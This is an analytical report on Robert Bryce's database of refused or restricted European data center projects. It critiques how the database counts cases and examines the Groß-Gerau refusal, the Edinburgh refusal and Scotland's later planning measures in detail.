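# The European Data Center Rejection Database and the opposition it records

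## What the database is, who made it and what it counts

The European Data Center Rejection Database is a list of data center projects that public authorities in Europe have refused or restricted. Robert Bryce, an American energy journalist, launched it in his Substack newsletter on 25 February 2026 with the help of a correspondent in Berlin. It followed a list of US cases he had published in December 2025. In May 2026 he released a free, searchable database with cases from around the world.

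Bryce (2026) launched the European list in *Europe To Big Tech* and offered it as evidence that the American fight over data centers has a counterpart in Europe. He began with the US, where police in Claremore, Oklahoma, had arrested a man who ran about 30 seconds over his allotted time while speaking against a data center at a public hearing. Denver had announced a moratorium, a temporary halt, on all new data centers, and Senator Bernie Sanders had called for a federal one. Bryce then turned to Europe, where two projects were refused a day apart in early February. A vote in the German town of Groß-Gerau went against a 174-megawatt project, and a unanimous decision in Edinburgh went against a large data center that didn't qualify as "green". Bryce concluded from the list as a whole that the European backlash is "just as fierce" as the American one, and he called it "growing".

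Those are two separate claims, and a list of refusals is only indirect evidence about either. To show growth, the compilers have to search earlier years as thoroughly as the latest one, or recent cases may be more numerous simply because they are easier to find. By "fierce", Bryce might mean the number of refusals, the share of proposed projects that fail, or how many angry people turn up at a council meeting. If one country refuses five of ten proposed data centers and another refuses twenty of two hundred, the first has fewer refusals, but most people would say its resistance is stiffer, or at least more effective. In the free introduction, Bryce doesn't say which he means. The list itself was behind a paywall, available to subscribers for $10 a month or $100 a year.

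### Megawatts and the two consents

A data center is a building full of computers that store and process data for online services and AI. Many look like warehouses from the outside (The Week, *The data center backlash*, 2026). The computers run day and night and turn nearly all the electricity they use into heat, so the building also needs cooling equipment. That equipment causes much of the noise and water use that neighbors complain about.

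Developers usually give a data center's size in megawatts (MW), meaning the electrical power it can draw. A thousand megawatts make a gigawatt. *Top 10 Reasons Why Communities Are Fighting Data Centers* (Bryce, 2026) cites figures from the firm Aterio for the 769 data centers under construction in the US, which have a combined capacity of 58 gigawatts, or about 75 MW each. The Groß-Gerau project was more than twice that average. Stratos, a project on 40,000 acres in Utah, is an extreme case. Its backers want up to nine gigawatts, and it could use more than twice as much electricity as the whole state does now, according to Bryce's (2026) Spectator article, *How anti-data center activists are taking on Big Tech*. The industry calls very large sites hyperscale data centers. Most of them serve one of the big cloud companies, such as Google, Microsoft or Amazon, and the legal threshold for the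 term differs from country to country.

A data center project needs two consents before it can be built and switched on, and either is of little use without the other. One is planning permission, the public authority's consent to build on a given site. In the US, the equivalent step is often a rezoning, in which a council changes what the law allows on a piece of land. The other is a grid connection, the network operator's agreement to supply the site with a stated amount of power.

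A project can fail at planning or at the grid connection, and different people decide each. Councillors, planning officials and sometimes ministers rule on the building. Network companies and energy regulators rule on the connection, usually on technical grounds and without a public audience. Public protest mostly affects the planning decision. Uptime Institute (2026), an advisory body for the data center industry, found that cancellations caused by protest typically come very early, while developers are still buying land or seeking zoning and planning decisions, before anyone has spent money on physical infrastructure. One campaigner told Fortune (2026) that more than a dozen projects had lost rezoning petitions in Indiana alone. Trouble getting electricity holds up at least as many projects. Denning (2026), in *Backyard Data Centers Can Puncture AI Resistance*, cited an estimate that perhaps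 half of the data centers due to start operating in 2026 would be late, and named trouble getting power as a big reason, alongside local resistance.

In a list of "rejections", a network operator's refusal to connect a data center because the network lacks capacity is poor evidence of what the neighbors think, even though it stops the developer just as a hostile council vote would.

### From wind turbines to data centers

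The format is older than the AI boom. Bryce has reported on rural fights over wind and solar power for about 16 years, and during that time he began logging cases in which a US community rejected a project, in what he called the Renewable Rejection Database. Bryce (2022) counted 325 "government entities" that had rejected or restricted wind projects since 2015. With solar included, Bryce (2023) listed 523 entries, 389 of them for wind.

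In February 2025, when the US list had 771 entries, Bryce started a second list for other countries in *Introducing The Global Renewable Rejection Database* (Bryce, 2025). It had 72 cases since 2023, from across Europe and from India, Australia, South Korea and Canada. He published it as a Google Sheet for paying subscribers, saying it had taken a lot of work. Six weeks later, *The Battery Backlash Is Real, It's Global, And It's Growing* (Bryce, 2025) introduced a third list, of battery storage projects, which began with 52 communities.

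Three lists were too cumbersome, so by September 2025 Bryce had merged them into one with help from his sons Jacob and Michael, a website designer. In *Belgian Wind Project Vetoed; Global Total Of Renewable Rejections Hits 1,104*, Bryce broke the merged list's 1,104 entries down into 584 wind, 448 solar and 72 battery, dating back to 2003. By May 2026 the total had reached 1,202.

Like-minded organizations took up the idea. American Experiment, a conservative think tank in Minnesota, keeps a similar list, *US Governmental Entities That Moved to Reject or Restrict Wind Projects*. The list refers readers to *Not In Our Backyard*, a report on rural opposition by Bryce that American Experiment also published. In Australia, the Institute of Public Affairs, a free-market think tank, released a record of more than 150 cases since 2008. In *The Alt-Energy Rumble Down Under*, Bryce claimed no credit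 for the record but noted that its lead researcher said Bryce's work had "inspired" it.

Bryce (2025) turned next to data centers. In *The Data Center Backlash Is Global*, dated 10 December, he announced a list of "more than two dozen" US rejections or restrictions, which he had compiled with a Berlin-based researcher named only as "Jacob" (probably Jacob Bryce). He argued that the rejections mattered because Big Tech would spend about $375 billion on data centers in 2025 and another $500 billion in 2026, and much of that spending depended on towns being willing to host the buildings. He saw the disputes as the same type of land-use conflict that he had been logging for wind and solar.

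Over the next two months he reformatted the US list, added more than a dozen entries, and launched the European one. In April, Bryce's *AI Rejected* (2026) gave subscribers a compendium of every US case he and Jacob had found since 1 January, with a map and polling data. The free worldwide database followed in May. Bryce described it as the only free, searchable online database of its kind and asked readers to email him any rejections it lacked. He didn't say what became of the European list, but the worldwide database presumably includes it.

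The number of European cases is harder to establish. Bryce gave no European total in the free introduction to the February article, and in the May announcement he gave totals only for the US. The announcements therefore lack the figures needed to test whether European opposition is "just as fierce" as American opposition. In both places, he also left out which European countries are covered, how far back the European cases go, and what an entry records. He got his US totals by year from "a simple search" of the database, so each entry must include at least a place and a date. In his articles he usually cites a local news story for each case, and the entries may well do the same.

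### Bryce's views, and his critics

Bryce is a journalist who lives in Austin, Texas, and spent a long time working at think tanks. He wrote for The Austin Chronicle for 12 years and was managing editor of the online publication Energy Tribune from 2006 to 2010. In 2010 he joined the Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank, as a senior fellow. These details come from *Robert Bryce*, a profile on DeSmog, a website that tracks opponents of climate policy and is critical of him. Orr's *Q&A*, a friendlier interview for American Experiment, also mentions his podcasts and films. His books include *Power Hungry* (2010), whose subtitle refers to "the myths of 'green' energy".

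Bryce has always been open about his views on wind and solar power. In a 2010 column quoted by DeSmog, he argued that hydrocarbons are here to stay and that the country should be "avidly promoting natural gas and nuclear energy". In his 2025 article on the global list, he argued that wind and solar can never supply enough electricity for the economy because too little land is available, and he offered the database as proof. He has called its numbers "irrefutable evidence" that land-use conflicts are the binding constraint on the growth of alternative energy.

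The person who compiled the renewable list was arguing for a position. His entries can still be accurate, since council votes are public and anyone can check the minutes. The greater risk is that he chose cases selectively or reads too much into the total.

Bryce's position on data centers is less settled than his position on wind and solar. "I am not anti-AI", he wrote in May 2026, explaining that he uses AI tools every day and is amazed at how fast they improve, but also that his daughter had lost an online writing job to AI the year before. He called the worry that America might lose the AI race to China valid, and allowed that opponents may be exaggerating the water problem and may be wrong about electricity bills. Still, he sympathizes with the residents. He loathes the word NIMBY ("not in my back yard"), which he considers a slur, and he writes about "Big Tech" in much the same tone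 as "Big Wind" and "Big Solar". He also sells subscriptions to a newsletter that regularly covers the backlash. But he doesn't have the kind of prior commitment on data centers that he has on wind and solar, and in these articles he seems more surprised by how fast the opposition has grown than vindicated by it.

Bryce has publicly corrected himself at least once. In the April article, he cited a study claiming that data centers raise nearby temperatures by an average of 2°C. A few hours after publishing, he found an analysis by the writer Andy Masley that called the claim "wildly misleading". Bryce toned down his description, added a note about the change, and referred readers to Masley. The correction concerned a side point rather than a database entry, so it is only mild evidence of how he would handle a disputed case.

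Robert Bryce's best-known critics have focused on his funding and his articles more than his lists. In October 2011, after The New York Times printed an op-ed in which he criticized renewable energy, the Checks and Balances Project petitioned the paper to disclose such contributors' financial ties. It objected that the Manhattan Institute took money from the fossil fuel industry. Arthur Brisbane, then the paper's public editor, rejected the petition in a reply that DeSmog reproduces. He wrote that experts generally have a point of view and that this category of funding made up about 2.5 percent of the institute's budget over ten years, though he granted that transparency about authors was an important issue. American Clean Power, the trade group for wind and solar companies, has been blunter. Its *Anti-renewable energy fabricator Robert Bryce continues charade as "journalist"* advertises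 a library of more than 20 fact checks of his work.

Bryce's own readers, most of them on his side, raised the more useful questions about method. One commented on the September 2025 article about his merged renewable list and asked for net figures, since the trend is still upward if communities in a region cancel five projects and approve seven. A reply conceded that wind and solar capacity is growing worldwide and pointed to published statistics for it. Another reader wondered about confirmation bias and asked what the same database would look like for gas, coal and nuclear plants, given that local people oppose most large infrastructure. The same objection applies to data centers. A list of refused data centers can't show that people object to data centers in particular unless someone also counts the refused warehouses and power lines.

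### What counts as a rejection or restriction

Bryce counts rejections and restrictions together. A rejection is a decision against a particular project, as when a council refuses planning permission. A restriction is a rule, pause or condition that limits data centers without refusing any single one. For example, the council in Tulsa, Bryce's hometown, voted unanimously in March 2026 to halt construction of new data centers for nine months. Bryce also grouped rejections and restrictions when he covered wind and solar, listing a moratorium in Carroll County, Arkansas, in the same roundup as state officials' veto of a single solar project in Michigan.

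Tracking both rejections and restrictions is reasonable, but their total isn't a number of projects. A moratorium might stop a dozen data centers, or none if no developer was planning to build there. Bryce's wording tends to blur this distinction. In May he wrote that "89 data centers" had been rejected or restricted in the US that year, and a few paragraphs later he called the same 89 "rejections". In his 2022 column, he cited an NBC News count of at least 40 cities, towns and counties that had approved moratoriums on solar power, then reasoned as if "40 Big Solar projects" had been rejected, though nobody had counted the projects.

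Other trackers use different criteria, which is one reason their totals differ so much from Bryce's. The day before he launched the European list, Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026) reported that the research firm Sightline had only nine canceled projects in its database. Sightline tracks moratorium proposals separately. Journalists also blur the difference between delays and cancellations. A widely repeated figure for early 2026 is 75 projects worth about $130 billion, which Denning's column describes as "blocked or delayed" and The Week describes as "blocked or canceled".

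The treatment of withdrawn projects is the least clear part of the count. A withdrawal can reasonably be called a rejection if the developer pulls out because a council is about to vote no. Bryce seemed to think so in December 2025, when he opened the article on the first US list with Google, which withdrew a plan for a 468-acre site in Indianapolis minutes before a vote it was expected to lose. Yet in The Spectator in May, he wrote that the rejection numbers for 2026 "don't include projects canceled or withdrawn due to local opposition", citing Compass Datacenters, which had just abandoned an 800-acre project in Virginia after intense pushback from residents. He did not say whether the same rule applied to 2025. If the earlier years include withdrawals and 2026 does not, the rise he reports is too small. If he excludes them throughout, the list omits many of the opponents' clearest wins,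 in Europe as well as in America.

Appeals raise a similar problem. A reader commenting on Bryce's article about the Australian list asked whether "rejection" meant a final rejection or "just a temporary setback", and also asked for a tally of the losses. The same question applies to the data center list, because a developer can appeal or propose a smaller building, and in some countries a minister can overrule the council. Bryce has not explained in his announcements whether he removes or marks an entry when that happens. If he never removes entries, the list can only grow.

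A count of rejections can also include the same project more than once. In early 2026, the city council of San Marcos, Texas, rejected a $1.5 billion data center campus for the second time, as Uptime Institute noted. Those votes would be two entries in a count of council rejections, but one in a count of projects that won't be built. The same problem can arise in many ways in Europe, where a committee, a full council and a court may each rule on one site, and a regional moratorium may cover a project that a town has already rejected.

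Bryce himself warns of an undercount. He calls the renewable totals "minimum numbers", and in February 2025 he guessed that the true figure for his global list could be 20 or 30 percent higher. He is surely right, because a small team working from news stories and readers' emails will miss cases. It probably misses more of them in languages it doesn't read, so a European list compiled from Berlin may well be more complete for Germany than for Portugal or Poland.

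This undercounting can distort the claim about growth because it changes over time. The first US data center list had "more than two dozen" entries in December 2025. By May 2026 the database listed 58 for 2024 and 2025 together. A few of the additions may date from the last weeks of December, but most must be older cases that Bryce and his helpers found later. The total for a past year rises as they keep looking, and they had been looking at the United States for longer than at Europe.

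## Groß-Gerau, Germany: a town council votes down a €2.5 billion project

Groß-Gerau is a town of 25,000 people about 30 km south of Frankfurt. On 3 February 2026 its council voted 18 to 14 against a data center campus that the American company Vantage Data Centers wanted to build on the edge of town. The town had been trying to keep any single large user off the land since 2023, as much because of small businesses and night air as because of the view. Bryce gave the case two sentences in his launch article and attributed the result to the fears about the size of the buildings and the skyline.

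The site covers 14 hectares of the Lausböhl industrial park, where the car logistics company ARS Altmann used to store vehicles. Vantage bought it in 2022, according to BeBeez's *Vantage denied permission for data center outside Frankfurt* (2026), a repost of a trade press report. Vantage planned to invest about €2.5 billion in up to five four-story buildings with a combined 174 MW. It already ran two 56 MW campuses near Frankfurt, in Offenbach and Raunheim, so the new one would have had over 50% more capacity than both combined. The town could expect tax revenue, some jobs, and waste heat that might be piped into homes.

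### What the council voted on

The council voted against opening contract negotiations with Vantage, which under German planning law was enough to stop the project. Headlines described the vote as a rejection of the project or a denial of permission, but it came at a much earlier stage, when the council had no building application to consider.

A German town controls what gets built in an area by adopting a *Bebauungsplan*, a binding land-use plan that can set the type of use and the height and bulk of the buildings. The council first resolves to draw up a plan, then collects early comments from residents and public agencies, publishes a full draft for more comments, and finally votes on it. On the same evening as the Vantage vote, the council resolved to draw up a plan for a different area. The official notice, Kreisstadt Groß-Gerau's *Bebauungsplan „Am Hermannsberg West“* (2026), invited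 the public to inspect the soil, wildlife and climate reports from 2 April to 11 May.

No landowner has a right to such a plan, and a town can't promise one by contract. The contracts instead bind the developer, for example to a building height or a traffic route. A developer whose project needs a new plan therefore depends on the council's goodwill throughout, and the council can stop the project by declining to start planning. When the council does plan, its aims must fit the region's planning goals, as Stadt Raunheim's *Stellungnahme der Verwaltung* explains for a neighboring town.

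The second tool is a development freeze (*Veränderungssperre*). Once a council has resolved to draw up a plan, it can block conflicting construction in the area for two years while it works out the details. Groß-Gerau's council first imposed a freeze on Lausböhl and the adjoining land in April 2023, the year after Vantage bought the site. The town made an error in publishing the freeze that couldn't be repaired, so in June 2024 the planning office proposed adopting it again, in Kreisstadt Groß-Gerau's *Bebauungsplan Lausböhl-Weidäcker* (2024). Without naming Vantage, the office wrote that it had concrete indications, partly from talks with the owner, that the area would go to one large user, and that this would hurt the town's image as a business location. It wanted the land for small and medium-sized firms in the trades and services.

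By 2025 the town was willing to consider a data center. The planning office wrote a long appraisal for councillors. Its summary, Kreisstadt Groß-Gerau's *Ansiedlung Rechenzentrum* (2025), scores the project from 0 to 5 in 14 categories. The office concluded that the project could work only under strict conditions, with binding contracts in place before any land-use planning began. The town was to use the contract negotiations to decide whether it still wanted the data center.

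The council refused to open those negotiations. Calling the result a rejection seems fair, because the council knowingly turned down a particular project. But since nobody refused a permit, Vantage had little to appeal against. This entry in Bryce's list will therefore probably last longer than one based on a refused application, although a later council could vote again.

### The arguments on each side

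The Christian Democrats (CDU) and a local voters' association, the FWG, wanted to negotiate. The Social Democrats (SPD), the Greens, the liberal FDP, the Left and another group of independents voted no. The FDP is usually the most business-friendly party in a German council, so the vote didn't split cleanly between left and right. If three councillors had changed sides, the talks would have gone ahead.

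The planning office was hardly more decided than the council. These are its marks on the most disputed points:

| Topic | Strengths | Weaknesses | Opportunities | Risks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jobs | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Tax and local value | 2 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| Waste heat | 3 | 4 | 5 | 4 |
| Local climate | 0 | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| Security and emergency services | 0 | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| Fit with the townscape | 2 | 4 | 3 | 3 |

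Across all 14 headings, strengths and opportunities total 76 points, as do weaknesses and risks. The office warned that the pros and cons aren't comparable in weight, so the tie means little in itself. Still, councillors on either side could have found support in the document.

The CDU's main argument was financial. Its group leader, Thomas Hlubek, called the decision "disastrous" and said the town was losing millions in tax revenue and a good investor, according to Brussels Signal's *German town turns down €2.5 billion data centre project by US investor*. When the vote made national news and drew heavy criticism on social media, the data analyst Tobias Lorenz pointed out that Groß-Gerau had asked the state finance ministry for €14 million in emergency aid only four months earlier.

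Susanne Theisen-Canibol, who leads the SPD group, replied that other people would earn the profits and the tax wouldn't stay in Groß-Gerau. Kreisstadt Groß-Gerau's planning office was closer to the SPD's view. It expected low to moderate revenue from trade tax, the local tax on business profits, and thought it would take about ten years to reach the forecast level. One likely reason trade tax would not bring in more is that German law divides a company's trade tax among its sites mostly according to wages, so a building with few staff brings its town little. Property tax would arrive at once but bring in much less. Hlubek could still be right, since even a modest share of the profits from a €2.5 billion project might come to millions, but the money wouldn't have arrived in time to help with the current debts.

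The office expected the data center to create fewer permanent jobs than ordinary businesses would on the same land. In the town's Odenwaldstraße business area, about 40 firms share 16.7 hectares, according to *Groß-Gerau*, a profile by the state environment agency HLNUG. Vantage alone would have used nearly as much land.

The Greens claimed that the campus would heat its surroundings like 93,000 ovens or 23,000 saunas. The arithmetic is correct if all 174 MW becomes heat, which is just under 2 kilowatts per oven. Vantage's spokesperson, Luka Kim, called the comparison misleading because most of the waste heat would stay in a closed water circuit, which the town could tap for its heating network. That answer is partly convincing, but a closed circuit only moves heat, and any heat that nobody buys would still go into the air. The planning office gave waste heat its only 5, for opportunity,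 but noted that the pipes would be expensive and hard to fit under the streets, that no household would have to connect, and that the town had no agreement with a utility to distribute the heat.

The better environmental argument was that large buildings would obstruct the cool air that flows into town at night from fields west of the site. Kreisstadt Groß-Gerau had raised this in 2024, citing studies by the chamber of commerce and the Technical University of Darmstadt, which both found that the Odenwaldstraße area already cools too little at night. According to HLNUG, buildings and paving cover about 89 percent of that area. But the old vehicle depot was completely paved, and the planning office thought that redevelopment could improve drainage and wildlife habitat there.

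Opponents also objected to the project's appearance. The Greens called it a "noisy, ugly monstrosity" with no connection to the town and its history. Kim said afterwards that Vantage could have lowered the buildings. Some people also feared that a data center would be a target for terrorists, so the planning office wanted a full risk analysis agreed with the airport, the state authorities and the utilities. Much of the opposition reflected distrust of the investor. Theisen-Canibol said the town wouldn't sell itself to a multi-billion-dollar company, and the mayor, Jörg Rüddenklau, said the town hadn't let itself be pressured.

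The best argument for opening the talks was that a contract could have settled height and waste heat. Opponents who thought the site wrong for any data center had less reason to want talks.

### Vantage after the vote

Vantage told the local press that it would digest the decision and then work out its next steps internally. The vote didn't affect its ownership of the land. On 17 April, ten weeks after the vote, its German subsidiary registered that it was lobbying on the reform of federal planning law, with the stated aim of practical rules for data centers, according to Lobbyregister's *BauGB-Novelle* (2026). The Groß-Gerau vote was probably not the only reason. The company had already made its case to the federal digital ministry in September 2025, in Vantage Data Centers' *Konsultation für eine Nationale Rechenzentrumsstrategie* (2025), and the ministry responsible for planning law had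 just circulated a draft bill.

### Why Frankfurt, and how its neighbors set limits

Data center companies want to be near Frankfurt's internet exchange, where networks pass traffic to one another, because a shorter distance means less delay for their customers. Hesse, the state that includes Frankfurt and Groß-Gerau, is Germany's leading location for data centers, according to *KI-Boom treibt Rechenzentren in Deutschland* (2026), a press release from the industry association Bitkom. Bitkom put investment in data centers across Germany at a record €23.5 billion in 2026, up 57 percent. Vantage's plan was worth roughly a tenth of that.

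The electricity grid has had trouble keeping up with demand, so developers may have to ask neighbors to accept a power plant as well as a data center, which can lead to a planning dispute. In Maintal, just outside Frankfurt, the American company EdgeConneX planned to run a data center on its own gas power plant until it could connect to the grid. The company dropped the gas plant after residents and politicians protested, but the data center remained under discussion, according to Ground News's summary of a Spiegel report.

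Even with a grid connection, a large campus needs a lot of backup power. In 2026 the regional authority, Regierungspräsidium Darmstadt, allowed the French company Data4 to install 65 emergency diesel engines in Hanau, east of Frankfurt (*Bekanntmachung über die Erteilung einer Genehmigung*, 2026). The engines may run for at most 360 hours a year in total. This first partial permit covers four modules of the campus.

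Frankfurt itself has used zoning to decide where data centers may go. By 2022, operators worried that the city would no longer meet all their wishes, and the press reported a plan that left only 75 hectares for growth, according to the preamble to a motion in Stadtverordnetenversammlung Wiesbaden's *Rechenzentrum* (2022). The city's assignment of particular areas to particular industries later led to a lawsuit, probably by the operator Global Switch, whose managing director had threatened one, as BeBeez reported. The limits presumably also led some developers to seek land in smaller towns nearby.

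Those towns have made their own rules. In May 2023, the county around Groß-Gerau issued guidelines recommending that towns allow data centers only on suitable sites and have them built compactly to save land (Kreis Groß-Gerau, 2023). Raunheim, in the same county, used zoning to steer data centers to places where their waste heat would be useful, and its council unanimously adopted a heating plan in June 2022 that identified such sites. Groß-Gerau, by contrast, used its freeze to hold off a data center.

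Other projects in Hesse have had mixed results since the vote. Stack Infrastructure's €3 billion project in Babenhausen fell through in July 2026. In August, Gießen cleared the way for its first data center, on a 16.75-hectare site, but no operator has been chosen yet. Baxtel's *Frankfurt Suburb Council Approves Data Center Proposal* contrasted the approval with "growing opposition" in the state.

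### Nierstein and Bad Vilbel

In November 2026, workers across the Rhine in Nierstein were preparing the grounds of a former American barracks for one of Europe's largest data centers. They were putting up nest boxes for birds, and lizards had to be moved before construction could start, according to Rhein-Zeitung's *Nistkästen und Schuttzäune* (2026). The Japanese company NTT had a land-use plan written for its data center, as the title of Verbandsgemeinde Rhein-Selz's *Bebauungsplan „Rhein-Selz-Park, II / Rechenzentrum“ Maßnahmenblätter* shows. Vantage had no such plan. The reuse of a barracks may not explain the different outcomes, since Vantage's site was also previously developed, as a vehicle depot that had fallen out of use.

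Bad Vilbel, just north of Frankfurt, is a closer comparison because the developer is the same. Vantage wants to build 160 MW there on about 10 hectares, right beside a new housing estate. That is more power per hectare than in Groß-Gerau. Residents petitioned against the campus, arguing that it would be about three times the usual size (petition text reproduced in *Stellungnahme zur Petition*). In February 2025, Vantage presented a change to the existing land-use plan to a council committee (Vantage Data Centers, *5. Änderung Bebauungsplan „Im Schleid“*, 2025). By November, the town and Vantage had a contract text with clauses on protecting wildlife and compensating for damage to the landscape (Stadt Bad Vilbel, *Städtebaulicher Vertrag über Maßnahmen zugunsten des Natur- und Artenschutzes*, 2025).

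Groß-Gerau's council declined to start this kind of bargaining, and Bad Vilbel's willingness to negotiate is the clearest difference between the two towns. The Bad Vilbel project had objectors too, and its location was probably worse from their point of view. A year later it was still among the 33 German projects of more than 100 MW, planned or under construction, that *Rechenzentren im Greenpeace-Check* (Kuhn and Vargas, 2026) ranked by their environmental and social effects. The report judged it one of six unacceptable projects, though Greenpeace applies strict standards and found only two of the 33 even tolerable.

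## Edinburgh, Scotland: a refusal over what counts as a green data center

On 4 February 2026, the day after the Groß-Gerau vote, councillors in Edinburgh unanimously refused permission for a 213 MW data center in the west of the city. They decided that the project wasn't a "green data center", a kind of building that Scottish planning policy favors but doesn't define. The developer appealed, and Scottish ministers have since taken over the decision.

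The site covers 5.86 hectares in South Gyle, a business district where the Royal Bank of Scotland once had its headquarters. The bank's buildings were demolished in 2022, according to Scottish Construction Now's *Edinburgh rejects ‘green’ data centre plan amid calls for clearer environmental standards*. The owner, Shelborn Asset Management, applied in August 2025 through a company called Shelborn Drummond. The plan was for two buildings, each with up to 65,000 square meters of floor space, and a new public park. The application was for permission in principle, which settles whether a development can go ahead and leaves most of the design for later.

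The council's planning officers had recommended approval, Wilson (2026) reported in *Edinburgh Council refuses planning permission for AI data centre*. No councillor from any party followed their advice, according to The Herald's *Edinburgh City Council rejects Gyle AI data centre*. Councillor Hal Osler proposed refusing the project under the local plan's policy for the area and the first two policies of the national planning framework, which cover the climate and nature crises and greenhouse gas emissions. In its decision notice of 9 February, the council concluded that the project wasn't a green data center under the national framework and that no other consideration outweighed this, according to New Project Media's *Edinburgh Council rejects planning app for 213 MW Shelborn Drummond green site* (2026).

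The council's main stated reason for the refusal, climate change, doesn't fit well with Bryce's account of the backlash. His launch article listed concerns that he thought Europeans and Americans shared, including property values, water, electricity costs and distrust of Big Tech, but it didn't list climate change.

### What "green" means in Scottish planning

National Planning Framework 4, the Scottish Government's national planning policy, includes green data centers in its list of "national developments", under the heading of the digital fiber network. This status establishes the need for a project but doesn't grant it planning permission, as the Scottish Parliament's research service explained in a briefing on its blog, SPICe Spotlight (2026). Objectors can still challenge a green data center's height, noise or location, but they can't argue that Scotland doesn't need it.

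A developer therefore gains a lot if the council accepts that its data center is "green", but the framework contains no test for this. For example, it sets no minimum for renewable electricity or heat reuse. People generally use the term for data centers that run on renewable power as far as possible, use energy and water sparingly, and reuse their waste heat. A very large data center can do all of that and still need an enormous amount of electricity.

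In June 2026, Ross Greer, a Green member of the Scottish Parliament, asked First Minister John Swinney how the government defined a green data center. Swinney replied that it is "one that has been approved with due account taken of the environmental implications". This is circular, since councils need the definition to decide whether to approve a project. Swinney added that planning authorities were responsible for weighing factors such as renewable energy and heat reuse case by case.

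Edinburgh's councillors had done roughly that four months earlier. In *Green Claims Meet Planning Reality*, Garry (2026) welcomed the refusal on behalf of the Cockburn Association, an Edinburgh heritage body, as a sign that planning authorities were starting to test environmental claims rigorously. The councillors were certainly more skeptical than their officers, but their rigor is hard to judge without a definition of a green data center. Another council could accept a similar project without obviously misreading the policy, and the developer could argue on appeal that the council refused the project for failing a test nobody had written down.

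### The developer's case and the objectors' case

Shelborn's planning consultants, Scott Hobbs Planning, set out much of its case in a *Request for Screening Opinion* (2025) before it applied. They pointed out that national policy supports green data centers, and that the site was previously developed and already had permission for six office blocks more than 33 meters high. The data center would be 18 to 32 meters high. They were considering solar panels and ground source heat pumps, and working on a plan to reuse waste heat.

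The consultants wrote the letter to persuade the council that the project didn't need an environmental impact assessment (EIA), a formal study of a development's likely effects on areas such as air, water, health and the climate. In nine pages, they gave no figure for electricity demand or carbon emissions and didn't mention backup generators, though they promised to include an energy strategy with the application. The council agreed that no EIA was necessary, and critics attacked that decision once the project became public in October.

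Avoiding the EIA may have hurt Shelborn. According to Greenberg's *Edinburgh Council Rejects Data Centre Proposal*, councillors refused the project partly because they felt the application didn't adequately address carbon emissions and environmental impact. An EIA would have been the natural place to address both.

The objectors' best evidence was the developer's estimate of the South Gyle project's emissions, which the campaign group Foxglove found on council planning websites. The estimate was equivalent to 220,436 tonnes of carbon dioxide a year, about as much as Edinburgh airport (Foxglove's *Data centres planned for Scotland* (2025)). If the data center ran at full power all year, that would be about 118 grams per kilowatt-hour, close to the recent average for British grid electricity. So the estimate seems to be based on ordinary grid electricity, including power from gas, regardless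 of any renewable contracts the operator might sign.

The Herald compared the data center's demand to that of every household in Glasgow and Edinburgh combined. The comparison holds for electricity but not for total household energy, since most homes there burn gas for heat. The regulator's figure for a typical home is 2,500 kilowatt-hours of electricity a year, so a constant demand of 213 MW would equal that of about 750,000 homes. Data centers rarely run at full power all the time, so the actual number of homes would be lower.

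Backup generators were the other main complaint. Days before the vote, campaigners argued that the generators' emissions undermined the project's green label, according to Data Centre Review's *Edinburgh Council rejects ‘green’ data centre plan for former RBS HQ site*. The strength of this objection depends on how often the generators run. A few hours of testing a month would add little to the yearly carbon total, though it could still bother people nearby. Councillors said the closest homes were 50 meters away, as New Project Media reported from the hearing, while the consultants had put them at 200.

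### The appeal

Shelborn appealed on 31 March 2026. In Scotland, such appeals are handled by a government division, the DPEA, and normally decided by an independent official called a reporter. The DPEA's public record, *PPA-230-2794 (Planning Permission Appeal)* (2026), shows that the case became harder for the developer over the summer. On 30 July the DPEA issued a ruling on whether the project needed an environmental impact assessment (EIA), apparently at the request of the environmental lawyers ERCS Legal. On 12 August Shelborn's agent confirmed that it would submit one.

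Five days later, ministers "recalled" the appeal. The reporter will still examine the case and make a recommendation, but ministers will take the final decision, according to the Scottish Government's *Data centre planning direction* (2026). They have not yet announced it. Ministers in England have overruled councils on data centers, and Scottish ministers could do the same here, since their policy supports green data centers in principle. Bryce's entry was accurate when he published it in February, but the refusal it records may be overturned.

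### Whether Scotland has frozen new permissions

The News International's *Data centre backlash hits $42bn of Europe projects* (2026), a press report from October, overstates Scotland's position when it says the country has frozen planning permission for new hyperscale sites. The Scottish Parliament voted for a pause and ministers endorsed the wording, but neither of the legal directions they issued in August and September stops a council from approving a data center.

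| In force or agreed (2026) | Measure | Legally binding | Scope | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17 August | Notification direction | Yes | Applications over 50 MW, new and pending | Councils must send ministers the papers within seven days |
| 16 September | Resolution of Parliament | No | "Hyperscale" projects, with no definition | Parliament's opinion that decisions should wait for national guidance |
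| 17 September | EIA direction | Yes | New applications over 50 MW | Developers must submit an EIA |

The government came to these measures slowly. In June, Swinney told Parliament that the criteria for judging data centers were already "very clearly set out in planning policy", as the political magazine Holyrood reported. By 25 June he was considering national guidance. In July his party, the SNP, voted to freeze all new data centers, which could have stalled an AI growth zone in Lanarkshire that is part of the UK government's plans (Stan (2026), in *Scotland weighs datacentre freeze that could stall UK AI*). The vote didn't bind ministers, who began with the notification rule.

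That rule lets ministers monitor proposed data centers without stopping any of them. The chief planner's letter to councils, *Planning* (Simpson, 2026), gave its purpose as "strategic oversight and monitoring". Both sides read the rule the same way. Steven Stewart, a planning lawyer, wrote in *Scotland’s new data centre planning direction* (2026) that it "does not amount to a moratorium", and the Scottish Greens complained that it hadn't paused a single project.

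On 16 September the Scottish Government announced the EIA rule in *Direction for new data centres* (2026). Later that day Parliament debated data centers at the Greens' request and agreed that nobody should approve or refuse a hyperscale project until the national guidance is complete. *Parliament votes to pause data centre applications until guidance is in place* (Jones, 2026) includes the full text. Jones runs Action to Protect Rural Scotland, a countryside charity that campaigned for the pause, and called it "a landmark day".

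The pause has no fixed end date. Parliament welcomed the government's commitment to produce guidance by the end of 2026, but in another clause it asked for a progress report by then and full publication within 12 months, which could mean September 2027. Labour politicians expect the guidance by the end of 2026. In the post *Progress on Data Centres in Scotland, but more work remains*, Labour MP Arthur (2026) added that the guidance would finally define a green data center.

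On 29 September Stop Climate Chaos Scotland, a coalition of more than 70 organizations, thanked the planning minister and asked what would stop councils from deciding applications. The coalition wrote in its letter, *New developments regarding hyperscale data centres* (2026), that the pause seemed to rely on a voluntary agreement between each developer and council. That matters because a developer can normally appeal if a council misses its deadline, so a council that waits may lose control of the decision. The coalition also noted that the EIA direction mentions only new applications, although the minister had told Parliament that it would cover existing ones too.

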